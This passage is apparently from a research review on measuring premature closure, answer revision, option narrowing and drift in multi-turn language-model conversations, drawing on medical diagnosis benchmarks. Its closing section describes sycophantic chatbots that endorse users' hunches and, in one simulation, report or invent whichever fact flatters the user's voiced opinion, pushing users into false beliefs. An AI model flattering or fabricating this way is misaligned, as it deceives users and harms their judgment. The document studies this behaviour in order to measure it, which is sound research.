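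Teja and colleagues think accuracy falls at the end because a model that still hasn't answered by then often couldn't put the image together. The different stopping rule may be another reason their pattern is much flatter than the earlier one. They note that their comparison is also observational, and making models answer at a fixed turn would test whether timing is the cause.

A smaller experiment by Laban and Hayashi provides better causal evidence. At the end of a sharded conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one last message. GPT-4o-mini then scored 66.5%, compared with 84.4% when it received the pieces together in a fresh conversation. For GPT-4o the scores were 76.6% and 90.9%. The last message supplied all the facts, so something in the history must have lowered the scores. The models' earlier answers are the most likely cause, but the history also contained their questions,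 explanations and guesses about what the user wanted.

### Putting the question first or last

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, directly controlled when the model answered. Their benchmark, MINT, has 1,035 diagnostic cases from five collections of medical questions. They split each case into pieces, such as the patient's age, main complaint and examination findings, for about nine turns per case.

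Eleven models worked through two versions of each case. In the question-first version, the model sees the question and the possible answers at the start. At each turn it can wait, answer or change its answer, and it is told to wait if the information is insufficient. In the question-last version, the same pieces of information arrive in the same order, but the question comes only at the end, so the model answers once, with all the facts.

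The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The last column is the share of question-first cases in which the model never answered.

| Model | Everything at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
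| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 0.2 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 50.3 |

GPT-5-mini was 19.0 points down when it first committed to an answer, but only 0.7 points down at the end. Med42-v2-70B, a model specialised in medicine, was 47.8 points down when it first committed and still 18.0 points down at the end.

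Fang and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first answer and the question-last answer. The largest difference, 62.6 points, was for Med42-v2-70B on a set of dermatology cases. Across the benchmark, this model answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options. An answer given without any information about the patient will naturally be worse than one based on the whole case.

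Comparing the *final* answer with the question-last answer is a better test of whether answering early does harm, because the model has every fact in both. On MedQA, five of the 11 models did about 10 to 25 points worse when the question came first. For the other six, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o4-mini, scores differed by less than 3 points in either direction. GPT-OSS-20B did 2.8 points better with the question first. For the strongest models, then, answering early did not measurably harm the final answer.

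This is better evidence about cause than sorting conversations by when the model happened to answer. But withholding the question not only prevents an early answer, it also prevents the model from reading each fact with the question in mind. A cleaner experiment would show the question at the start in both versions and forbid the model to answer until the end in one of them.

The last column of the table also matters because the question-first scores count only the cases in which the model gave an answer. If never answering counts as a failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6's final accuracy drops from 93.2% to 73.0% and MedGemma-27B's from 76.4% to 38.0%, while GPT-5-mini's is still 94.0%. Fang and colleagues found that models that wait longer tend to lose less accuracy at first commitment. Part of the reason may be that these models never answer some cases they would have got wrong. A study of early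 answering should therefore report how often the model never answered.

The best-known result from MINT is that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. The abstract presents this as a finding about the models in general, but the exact figure, 55.3%, appears with the results for GPT-5-mini. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Given that mean and standard deviation, at most about 40% of first answers can fall in the first two turns, so the 55.3% must come mainly from shorter conversations, or else the count leaves out the opening turn with the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average in the nine-turn cases.

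Because the cases differ in length, the information level i/L from the guessing games would be a better unit here than the number of turns.

### What laboratory results do

Fang's team also tested whether some facts prompt a model to answer. They spread each of the 249 MedQA cases that contain laboratory results over ten turns, and varied only whether the results appeared at turn 2, 5 or 10.

When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75.0% of cases. It gave its first answer at the turn when the results came in 13.9% of cases when that was turn 5, and in 8.3% when it was turn 10. The effect of early results was stronger for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests (88.0%) than for other diseases (45.5%).

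These percentages probably come from far fewer than 249 cases. All of them fit a sample of 36, with 25 cases that depend on laboratory tests and 11 that don't. For instance, 75.0%, 13.9% and 8.3% are 27, 5 and 3 out of 36.

The fall from 75.0% to 8.3% is also partly automatic. A model can give its *first* answer at turn 10 only if it hasn't answered already, and most conversations have an answer by then. It is fairer to divide by the conversations that are still open:

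commitment rate at turn t = first answers at turn t / conversations with no answer before turn t

Suppose the model answers before turn 10 in 90 of 100 conversations, and in 8 of the remaining 10 it answers at turn 10, when the results arrive. The commitment rate at turn 10 is 80%, even though only 8% of all the conversations have their first answer then.

This problem hardly affects the 75.0% figure, because GPT-5-mini rarely answered before seeing any facts. Early laboratory results seem to prompt an answer, but confirming this would require knowing how often the model answers at turn 2 when that message contains something else, such as the patient's medical history.

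Answering sooner did not make GPT-5-mini less accurate overall. Its first answers were right in 76.8% of cases when laboratory results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.5%, 75.6% and 69.1%. Laboratory results are often strong evidence, so answering when they arrive can be reasonable.

The abstract nevertheless recommends keeping such results for later turns, to prevent a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%. That number matches the difference between asking the question first and asking it last, with the results late in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right at first commitment 69.1% of the time when the question came first and 92.4% when it came last.

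Early results may do harm in some fields, but the number of cases is very small. In dermatology, where laboratory tests matter less, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right in 6 of 11 cases with early results and 10 of 11 with late ones. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it was right more often with early results (65%) than with late ones (48%).

### When the model corrects itself later

GPT-5-mini's first answers in MINT were often wrong, but its final answers were nearly as good as if it had received all the information at once. This may not be premature closure, because closure means settling on a conclusion, and a model that changes its answer when the next fact arrives hadn't settled. Its early answer was more like the first, provisional diagnosis in the brain tumour case. First commitment therefore shows when a model starts to favour one answer openly. Whether the model has settled on that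 answer depends on how it responds to later evidence, and in MINT most models corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones.

When people or software act on a model's first answer, the accuracy of that answer is the one to report, even if the model would have improved later. In MINT, the remaining facts arrive whatever the model says, but a real patient who hears a diagnosis may stop describing symptoms, or leave. The bakery owner might cut her prices after the second message and never mention the parking. An agent that can make payments or delete files may act on its first answer before anyone corrects it.

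MINT's instructions also let the model change its answer at every turn. Ordinary users don't offer this, so the small lasting harm from answering too soon that was measured in the best models may be somewhat underestimated.

### When is there enough information?

All these measures assume that an answer given before the last piece of information is premature, which isn't always true. Suppose Jay's friend has said that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but hasn't mentioned the melting. "Three hours" follows from what the model has been told, and nothing suggests that more is coming. The answer is wrong, but most people would have given it too. To call an answer premature, a researcher needs to know whether the evidence at that turn was enough.

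For some problems, a computer can work out whether a model has answered too soon. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built problems that require the model to ask for missing facts. The model has enough information once only one answer fits everything known. In one of their examples, an animal can swim, and it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the model learns that the animal has gills, only the shark remains, and the model should answer. If the animal has no gills, three candidates remain, and the model should keep asking.

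The conversation ends when the model answers, so the model can't correct itself. The researchers record whether the answer was right and whether the facts the model had collected were enough to determine it. They call the second measure *final sufficiency*. On logic puzzles with three missing facts, GPT-5 collected enough in 95.5% of conversations and was right in 97.3%. Gemini 3 Flash collected enough in only 40.5% but was right in 67.5%, so in at least 27% of its conversations it gave a right answer that its information didn't establish. Each puzzle's answer is either true or false, so a guess has a good chance of being right, and much of the early stopping can't be detected from accuracy alone.

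Teja and colleagues found something similar in conversations that revealed an image layer by layer. Nearly three in ten correct answers came before the model had seen the layer it needed to answer. The models were probably relying on what such scenes usually contain.

Final sufficiency can also be used to detect the opposite fault, which is asking more questions after having enough information. GPT-5 did this in 81.5% of the three-fact puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash in 27.0%. A test that penalises only early answers would give a perfect score to a model that never stops asking, so it makes sense to report both rates.

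Most real questions have no exact point at which the evidence becomes sufficient. The bakery owner's facts, for example, will never rule out every cause but one. Someone has to decide how probable an explanation must be before the model should act on it, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with asking another question. A probability of 0.6 might be enough for a summary to a business partner, if the model states it, but it wouldn't be enough for closing the shop.

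*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also looked inside the model, using classifiers called probes to detect from its hidden states whether it had enough information to answer. Probes that could detect missing information in a single message mostly failed on conversations. In three of four models, they performed at or below chance at the layers where they had worked before. Probes trained on conversations did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.925. However, the wording of the user's messages and features of how the conversations were built, such as their total length, also predicted much of this result, so the probes may have picked up those patterns instead of the model's own estimate of what is missing.

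A model can also prefer an answer before it states one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracked how strongly a model favoured each of a fixed set of answers as it wrote. The preference settled before the answer appeared in the text, including when that answer was wrong. A model that keeps replying "wait" in MINT may therefore already lean heavily toward one diagnosis. Measuring its confidence in each option at every turn, in a copy of the conversation, would help show whether it does.

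### When the model should not answer at all

Handler and colleagues, whose tests included the child with appendicitis, ran three tests and counted how often five models answered when they shouldn't have. They didn't record when a model first answered.

The first test used multiple-choice questions from MedQA and from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African medical schools, with the right option removed from half of the questions. On those questions, choosing any remaining option was an error, because models could abstain. The second test used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a health dataset with scoring criteria written by physicians. The third used 191 adversarial queries that physicians had designed to elicit unsafe answers.

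Each cell shows the percentage of inappropriate answers with an ordinary prompt, then with a safety prompt.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
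| Adversarial queries | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

For multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the other tests, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty instead of speculating.

The safety prompt reduced inappropriate answers in every model and every test, and usually had only small drawbacks. On multiple-choice questions that still included the correct option, accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point in four of the models. This average excludes Grok 3, which improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones. In HealthBench conversations with enough information, the models asked for clarification or escalated about 3.5% of the time with either prompt, so the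 safety prompt didn't make them noticeably more hesitant there. But even with the safety prompt, every model still answered adversarial queries inappropriately more than half the time.

The models' rankings change from test to test. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an option when every option was wrong, but the least likely to give in to an adversarial query. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the five models on the altered questions and the second worst on HealthBench. The three tests don't seem to measure one general tendency to answer too soon, so a single "premature closure rate" for a model would be misleading.

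The altered questions are the least like premature closure in the medical sense, because the model has the complete case and waiting would bring no new facts. The model's error is picking an option when it should reject them all, and the habit of always picking one in an exam may explain much of that.

HealthBench is closer, but the results there depend on how the study defines an inappropriate answer. Most of the failures were on vague questions with no sign of danger, where the models' rates ranged from 73% to 96%. On vague questions that might be urgent, they ranged from 5% to 36%. For the low-risk questions, a reply counted as premature closure if it answered directly without seeking clarification. In one example, a patient describes recurring hand tremors with hardly any context. Grok 3 lists possible causes in detail, offers interim advice and then recommends follow-up care. The researchers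 present this as premature closure because the model should have put finding out more first. But a list of possible causes keeps the alternatives open, which is the opposite of what the bakery model did. (GPT-5.4 supplied the labels behind the main results, although it was also one of the models under test.)

None of these rates measures drift. HealthBench conversations can have several turns, but the study scores only one reply in each, which can't show whether the earlier turns made an inappropriate answer more likely. The same tests could measure drift if researchers repeated them at several points in a conversation. For instance, they could remove the right option from a set of questions, then ask those questions at the start of some conversations and after ten neutral turns in others. If a model chose a wrong option 64% of the time at the start and 80% after ten turns, the conversation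 would have made it worse. If the rate stayed at 64%, the model would be answering too readily from the first turn but not drifting.

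## How is it measured whether a model keeps other answers open?

An early answer does less harm if the model can still abandon it, as GPT-5-mini usually could in MINT. Researchers measure this by tracking either what happens to an answer after the model gives it or the whole set of answers the model still treats as possible.

### How often answers change

Fang and colleagues compare the first answer with the last in every MINT case. The *wrong-to-right rate* is the share of cases in which a wrong first answer became right, and the *right-to-wrong rate* is the share in which the reverse happened. They report that in commercial models the wrong-to-right rate was up to 10.6 times the right-to-wrong rate.

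Both rates are shares of all cases, which makes their ratio hard to interpret. A model whose first answers are mostly right has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. It is fairer to divide each rate by the size of the group it starts from:

errors corrected = wrong-to-right rate / share of first answers that were wrong

right answers lost = right-to-wrong rate / share of first answers that were right

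The table applies this to four models on MedQA, using the published rates and each model's accuracy at its first answer.

| Model | Published ratio | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.8 | 85% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 50% | 1% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 8.0 | 56% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.9 | 26% | 62% |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have similar ratios, but GPT-5-mini corrected most of its errors and Claude only half. OLMo-2-7B abandoned most of its right answers and corrected only a quarter of its errors. Its ratio is still 0.9 because it started with more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so it corrected about as many answers as it abandoned.

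The ratio can also be higher than 10.6. On a set of 99 dermatology cases, Med42-v2-8B has a ratio of 38.8, because it corrected 38 wrong answers and lost one right one. In 11 of the 55 combinations of model and dataset, the model lost no right answers, so the ratio is undefined.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong also misses some changes. OLMo-2-7B changed its answer in 93% of MedQA cases, but only 37% went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the rest, it swapped one wrong answer for another or returned to its original answer.

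### When a consistency score rewards stubbornness

New facts arrive throughout a MINT case, so a change of answer there may be a good response to evidence. Other tests add no facts and check only whether the model stands firm. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, asked six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions, then challenged the answers over eight rounds with messages such as "Are you sure?" and "Most people disagree with this." Their score, *Position-Weighted Consistency*, gives early rounds more weight:

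PWC = Σᵢ sᵢ γⁱ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model still gives the right answer in round *i* and 0 otherwise, counting rounds from zero. The discount γ lies between 0 and ½, so each round counts for more than all later rounds together. With γ = 0.4 and four rounds, a model that is right only in the first two scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A model that is wrong only in the second scores 1 + 0.16 + 0.064 ≈ 1.22, although it was right more often.

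The published results show the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 63% of follow-up rounds and Mistral Large in 50%, yet Mistral Large scored slightly higher, 1.53 against 1.51. On average, it kept its initial answer longer.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a good model should also correct its own mistakes, but they focus on questions that the model first answered correctly. None of the challenges contains any evidence, so keeping the first answer is always right. A program that always repeated its first answer would get the maximum score, and the test wouldn't detect that it can't correct an error.

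The same problem affects their proposed remedy, which adds a confidence score to each earlier answer in the history. The scores raised GPT-4o's average accuracy over the eight rounds from 71.3% to 74.8%. They might also make the model more likely to keep wrong answers, but testing that would require conversations that begin with a wrong answer.

### Scoring holding and moving separately

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring both abilities. Its "stick-or-switch" test uses medical multiple-choice questions. The model first chooses between two of the options. At each later turn, the user suggests another option and asks whether the model wants to stick or switch.

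To measure holding, the researchers start by offering the right answer and then suggest only wrong ones. The test ends as soon as the model switches its answer. To measure moving, they first offer a wrong option alongside "none of the above". If the model correctly chooses "none of the above", they then suggest either the right answer or another wrong one.

They tested 17 models on three sets of questions. The table shows percentages for five models on MedQA.

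| Model | Right with all options at once | Right answer held to the end | Moved to a wrong suggestion | Moved to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 28.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 49.2 | 47.7 |

Llama 3.1 70B accepted the right answer almost as often as GPT-5.2, but it also accepted 38.5% of the wrong suggestions, so the first result alone doesn't show an open mind. GPT-5.2 distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones much better, though it accepted 20.1% of the wrong ones on harder cases from medical journals.

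A model with a fixed ranking of the options would lose no accuracy in this test, because an answer it ranks above all the others would also win each comparison when they are presented one at a time. The losses must therefore come from the suggestions swaying the model or from randomness in its replies, and each extra turn is another opportunity for either to cause an error. A model with an independent 95% chance of choosing correctly at each of four turns would finish with the right answer in only 81% of conversations.

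The Qwen 3 result looks like a technical fault. The Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all scored about 6% on MedQA, which has five options per question, and about 13% on the other two sets, which have four. Tossing a coin at every turn would give almost the same scores, because the right answer would survive four choices 6.25% of the time and three choices 12.5% of the time. All three models did far better when they were given all the options together. They may have handled the step-by-step prompt badly, or the software may have misread their replies. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA falls from 16.4 points to about 7.5.

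This also weakens the paper's claim that models accept right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which it calls "blind switching". On MedQA, the two rates are within three points of each other for only two other models, the smallest ones, which have one billion parameters each.

Another version removes the right answer, so the model should keep choosing "none of the above" whatever the user suggests. GPT-5.2 did this to the end on 69.5% of MedQA questions, and the average over all models was 25.0%. Guo and colleagues also report how much lower these rates are than when all options are shown at once, but that comparison is unreliable because the baseline figures in their abstention table are identical to the accuracies from the test that included the right answer.

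The test of whether a model changes its answer starts from "none of the above", so it doesn't measure whether a model can drop a wrong answer it has already defended. That would be a harder test for the bakery model, which had written a whole plan around prices.

### Patients with several conditions

Sometimes more than one answer is right, and the model has to keep looking after finding one. In CLIMB, Kesmen and colleagues give each simulated patient between one and four conditions. The model playing the doctor can ask up to 20 questions, and is told that the patient may have several diseases and that it shouldn't stop after finding a likely one. None of the six models named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of consultations.

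The conversation is only part of the problem. For patients with two conditions from one of the benchmark's two sources, the best model found the exact set in 23% of cases even when it received the full record. A simple statistical classifier, trained on about 80,000 similar cases, managed 91%, so the information was there. When models had to ask for it, the best result was 9%. (They ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which may have held them back.)

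In 47% of consultations in the experiment with two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6's final answer included only the condition that came up first. It included both conditions in 17%.

To see when a diagnosis disappears, the team took a reading after every question, outside the consultation itself, by asking the same model which diagnoses the evidence so far supported. The readings give a measure of what the model lost:

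share lost = true diagnoses named earlier but missing at the end / true diagnoses named at any point

In four open models, this share was 18% when the model decided to stop. The researchers then made the models continue, and only 7% of the diagnoses found earlier stayed missing from every later reading. So more than half of the missing diagnoses came back. New answers from the patient may have brought some of them back, but a single reading also varies by chance.

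The team found that after the stopping point, the share of true diagnoses that had appeared in at least one reading rose by 6.6 percentage points, while the share of wrong diagnoses that resembled the case rose by 6.1. These similar increases are a clear sign of chance variation, since extra readings mostly gave every plausible diagnosis another chance to appear. Researchers should therefore take several readings at the same turn before counting an option as dropped.

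The share lost also leaves out diagnoses that the model never considered. In 46% of these four models' consultations where another condition was as severe as the opening one, that other condition did not appear in any reading before the stop. A study therefore needs to report both how often a model drops a diagnosis and how often it never considers one.

Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions with patients who had two conditions, its list included an average of 1.3 of them. Most of what it added after the point where it would have stopped on its own was wrong.

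### Listing the options and measuring their spread

Conversations outside a benchmark usually have no fixed set of candidate answers. A researcher can build one by asking the model at each turn, in a copy of the conversation, which explanations are still possible and how likely each one is. The researcher then groups answers that mean the same thing and counts the options that remain.

A count treats a strong rival and a remote possibility alike. *Entropy* measures how evenly the probability is spread:

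H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option *i*, and an option at zero contributes nothing. Suppose a model begins with four options at 0.25 each. Each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the entropy H is 2 bits. If the probabilities later become 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. The number of options with nonzero probability has halved, from four to two, but the entropy has fallen by about three quarters because one of those two has a probability of only 0.1. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an effective number of options, which falls from 4 to about 1.4.

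New evidence can justify a fall in entropy. In the bakery conversation, the probabilities of the three answers began at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives an entropy of about 1.6 bits. If the owner had added that the roadworks ended in June without bringing anyone back, the justified update would have lowered the entropy to about 1.3 bits. She had added no facts, but the model gave prices a probability of 0.95 and split the rest equally, which lowered the entropy to about 0.3 bits.

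Unlike confidence in a fixed claim, entropy should fall on average when evidence arrives, even for a perfect reasoner. It can also rise for good reasons, for example when a test refutes an explanation that had a probability of 0.9. Entropy doesn't show which option has which probability. If two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 swap values, the model now strongly favors the other option, but the entropy is still 0.47 bits. The results should therefore list each option and its probability alongside the entropy.

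The formula also assumes that exactly one option is right. If prices and the competitor may both have driven customers away, each cause needs its own yes-or-no probability. The researcher can compute the entropy of each yes-or-no question and add the results. Kesmen and colleagues measure the uncertainty about a patient's set of conditions this way.

Agreement among repeated samples can also supply the probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Later methods usually group two answers if each implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that such strict grouping can't represent answers that only overlap. For example, "the competitor took her customers" and "customers found her bread too expensive next to the competitor's" are related but not equivalent. Methods that use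 degrees of similarity can represent this overlap. With strict groups, it helps to keep the same list of groups for the whole conversation. Otherwise an option can disappear because the software merged it with another, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

Small samples also make a model look more closed than it is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the usual number of about ten answers tends to miss some meanings, so both the count and the entropy come out too low. One correction, borrowed from ecologists who estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, is

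estimated options = k × n / (n − f)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *k* the number of different meanings and *f* the number of meanings that occur only once. Suppose six of ten answers give prices as the cause, two the competitor, one the roadworks and one the quality of the bread. The estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, one more meaning than the sample contains. The error is usually larger when there are many options, so ten answers per turn would tend to understate how much a conversation narrowed.

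The wording of the question matters too. In *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity*, Jhang (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, how likely it was that an action had been completed when the text only described it as under way. When the model gave one estimate after reasoning, that estimate was 95% or more in 26% of cases. When it gave five estimates, their average was that high in only 1% of cases. Averaging alone makes extreme values rarer, and the experiment involved no conversation, but the result is another reason to keep the question the same at every turn.

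### Ruled out, or no longer mentioned

An option can drop out of a conversation because of evidence against it or because nobody mentioned it again. Which of these happened matters more than how many options were dropped. In the bakery conversation, the news about the roadworks would have been a reason to rule them out, but the model simply left them out of its summary.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by recording three things for each option at each turn: whether the model mentions it, whether the conversation contains a reason against it, and what probability the model gives it in a copy of the conversation. If the summary omits the competitor but the model still gives it a probability of 0.3, the model has kept the option open. If the probability is 0.02 and no fact explains why, the model has shown premature closure. Both cases serve the owner badly because she reads only the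 summary.

A model can also do the opposite and keep using an option after the user has ruled it out. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a rollout failed. The assistant adds the causes but still plays down the failure as it would for a board.

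Lin and colleagues measured how much of an old interpretation survives after a clarification when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash do writing, planning and coding tasks. The average scores, where higher means more survives, were 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption is harder to remove from code because the program's structure depends on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous request came before the clarification, and in 50.0% when the clarification came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, so people should check a sample of the scores.

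The paper recommends that an assistant track whether each assumption is tentative, confirmed, unresolved or ruled out. An ordinary summary can preserve every fact but lose this status, because it may present a guess as settled.

### Brainstorming, advice and planning

People narrow their options in conversation as well. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) describes a phase of exploring, then a phase of using simple rules to reach a decision. Researchers studying advice conversations therefore have to check whether the number of options falls too early or without a reason. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a system for weighing competing goals, cites older experiments in which people reconsidered alternatives they had discarded, and in which the final choice could depend on the path they took.

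The model's role in a conversation seems to affect how ideas develop. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people refined an idea with a model's help, and the researchers measured how far each idea lay from the average of everyone's first ideas. This distance grew by 0.07 when the model asked questions, but shrank by 0.03 when it made suggestions and by 0.09 when it led the process. The analysis was exploratory, and it measured whether different people's ideas became more alike, not how many ideas each person kept open.

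A model can get stuck on one kind of idea within a session, or it can produce the same ideas in every session. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single diversity score can't show which problem is getting worse. Only the first is a candidate for drift. To detect it, the paper recommends tracking how diversity builds up within a session and comparing sessions by their first ideas.

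Two studies of models talking to each other come closer to a turn-by-turn measure. In *When Models Choose the Question* (2026), models proposed discussion questions separately, then rewrote them after exchanging comments. Across 576 forums, the share of questions that offered two explicit alternatives rose by 45.4 percentage points. This clearly shows narrowing, though in the form of the questions rather than the answers. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares the meaning of each turn with the average of all earlier turns and with the first speaker's framing. This method needs no list of options, but it would count an irrelevant remark as new.

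*Why This and Not That?* (2026) tested an advice assistant that tracks which aspects of a decision the user has considered and points out the dominant one. When users continued the conversation, they moved to a different aspect 74.4% of the time. The study had no comparison group, so this doesn't show that the assistant caused the change. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), simulated decision-makers planned school timetables with several kinds of assistant. Shorter conversations may partly reflect stopping too soon at a worse plan, so quick agreement isn't necessarily efficient.

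There is little evidence on open-ended conversations. None of these studies tracks the same named options and their probabilities from the first turn of an ordinary advice conversation to the last. Option counts and entropy are well-defined in such conversations, but nobody has established how fast they normally fall or how large a fall should cause concern.

A longer list is also not always better. In CLIMB, the overlap score is the number of correct diagnoses the model names divided by the number of diagnoses that are either true or named by the model. For a patient with two conditions, a model that names both and adds two wrong ones scores 2/4, the same as a model that names only one of the conditions (1/2). Each wrong diagnosis could also lead to a needless test. The bakery owner would gain little from twenty possible reasons for her lost customers. She asked where to start, and the model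 could have told her to look at prices first while keeping the competitor and the roadworks on the list.

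## How is drift measured when user and model strengthen each other's beliefs?

In the bakery conversation the owner never offered an opinion, so only the model drifted. Suppose she had opened with a hunch that her prices were the problem, to which she would have given a probability of 0.4. The model replies that this is very plausible and explains how regulars react when bread prices rise. She takes this as a second opinion, moves to 0.6, and writes back that she is now fairly sure. The history now contains her hunch, the model's endorsement and her firmer version, and the next reply builds on all of them. She then moves to 0.8, although neither she nor the model has learned anything new about her customers.

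*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) divides this feedback loop into four pathways. The user's and chatbot's messages each influence what the other writes later, and each side's messages also influence its own later ones. Complaints about sycophancy concern the influence between user and chatbot, but a chatbot can also sustain the loop by staying consistent with its own earlier messages. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes a psychiatric hypothesis in which the chatbot also copies the user's way of speaking and produces highly personalised content.

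Measuring only the model's confidence can miss the drift entirely. Suppose the model would give the price explanation a probability of 0.4 at every turn, but its replies mention only facts that support that explanation. The model's confidence stays flat while the owner's rises to 0.9. The model can also reach 0.95 while the owner remains unconvinced. A study therefore has to record her confidence as well, in the same fixed claim at every turn, on a form outside the chat so that her numbers don't enter the conversation history.

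Rating the same claim repeatedly may make a participant stick to an earlier rating or think harder about the claim. With a model, researchers can avoid such effects by asking for the rating in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, but they can't do this with a person. They can instead have some participants rate the claim at every turn and others only at the start and end. If both groups finish with about the same confidence, the extra ratings probably had little effect.

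### An ideal reasoner with a flattering source

It is tempting to blame such loops on gullible users. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to see whether a perfect reasoner would be safe. The user considers a claim that is in fact false, and starts at 0.5. Each round has four steps:

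1. The user voices an opinion, choosing sides in proportion to her belief. At 0.7 she voices the false claim 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6.
3. It mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make the fact up.
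4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot for each value of π, a parameter that sets how often the chatbot is sycophantic. Each message multiplies or divides the user's odds that a claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, her confidence in the claim passes 99% once she has seen twelve more messages for it than against it. They call it a catastrophic spiral if this happens within 100 rounds.

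With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happen, since the set-up limits their probability to no more than (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1, because the chatbot then amplifies whichever opinion the user voiced first. A chatbot that made up random facts, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals.

Banning false statements helps but doesn't solve the problem. Take a chatbot that reports only true facts and always picks the more pleasing one. If the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she voices the truth, a misleading fact gets through only when both facts mislead, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). With *q* as her confidence in the false claim,

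P(next message supports the false claim) = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

At 0.5 this gives 40%, the same as an impartial chatbot, so a researcher who checked only the opening turns would see nothing wrong. Above about 0.71 it exceeds 50%, and the conversation tends to push her further. Three more misleading messages than truthful ones are enough to take her past that point.

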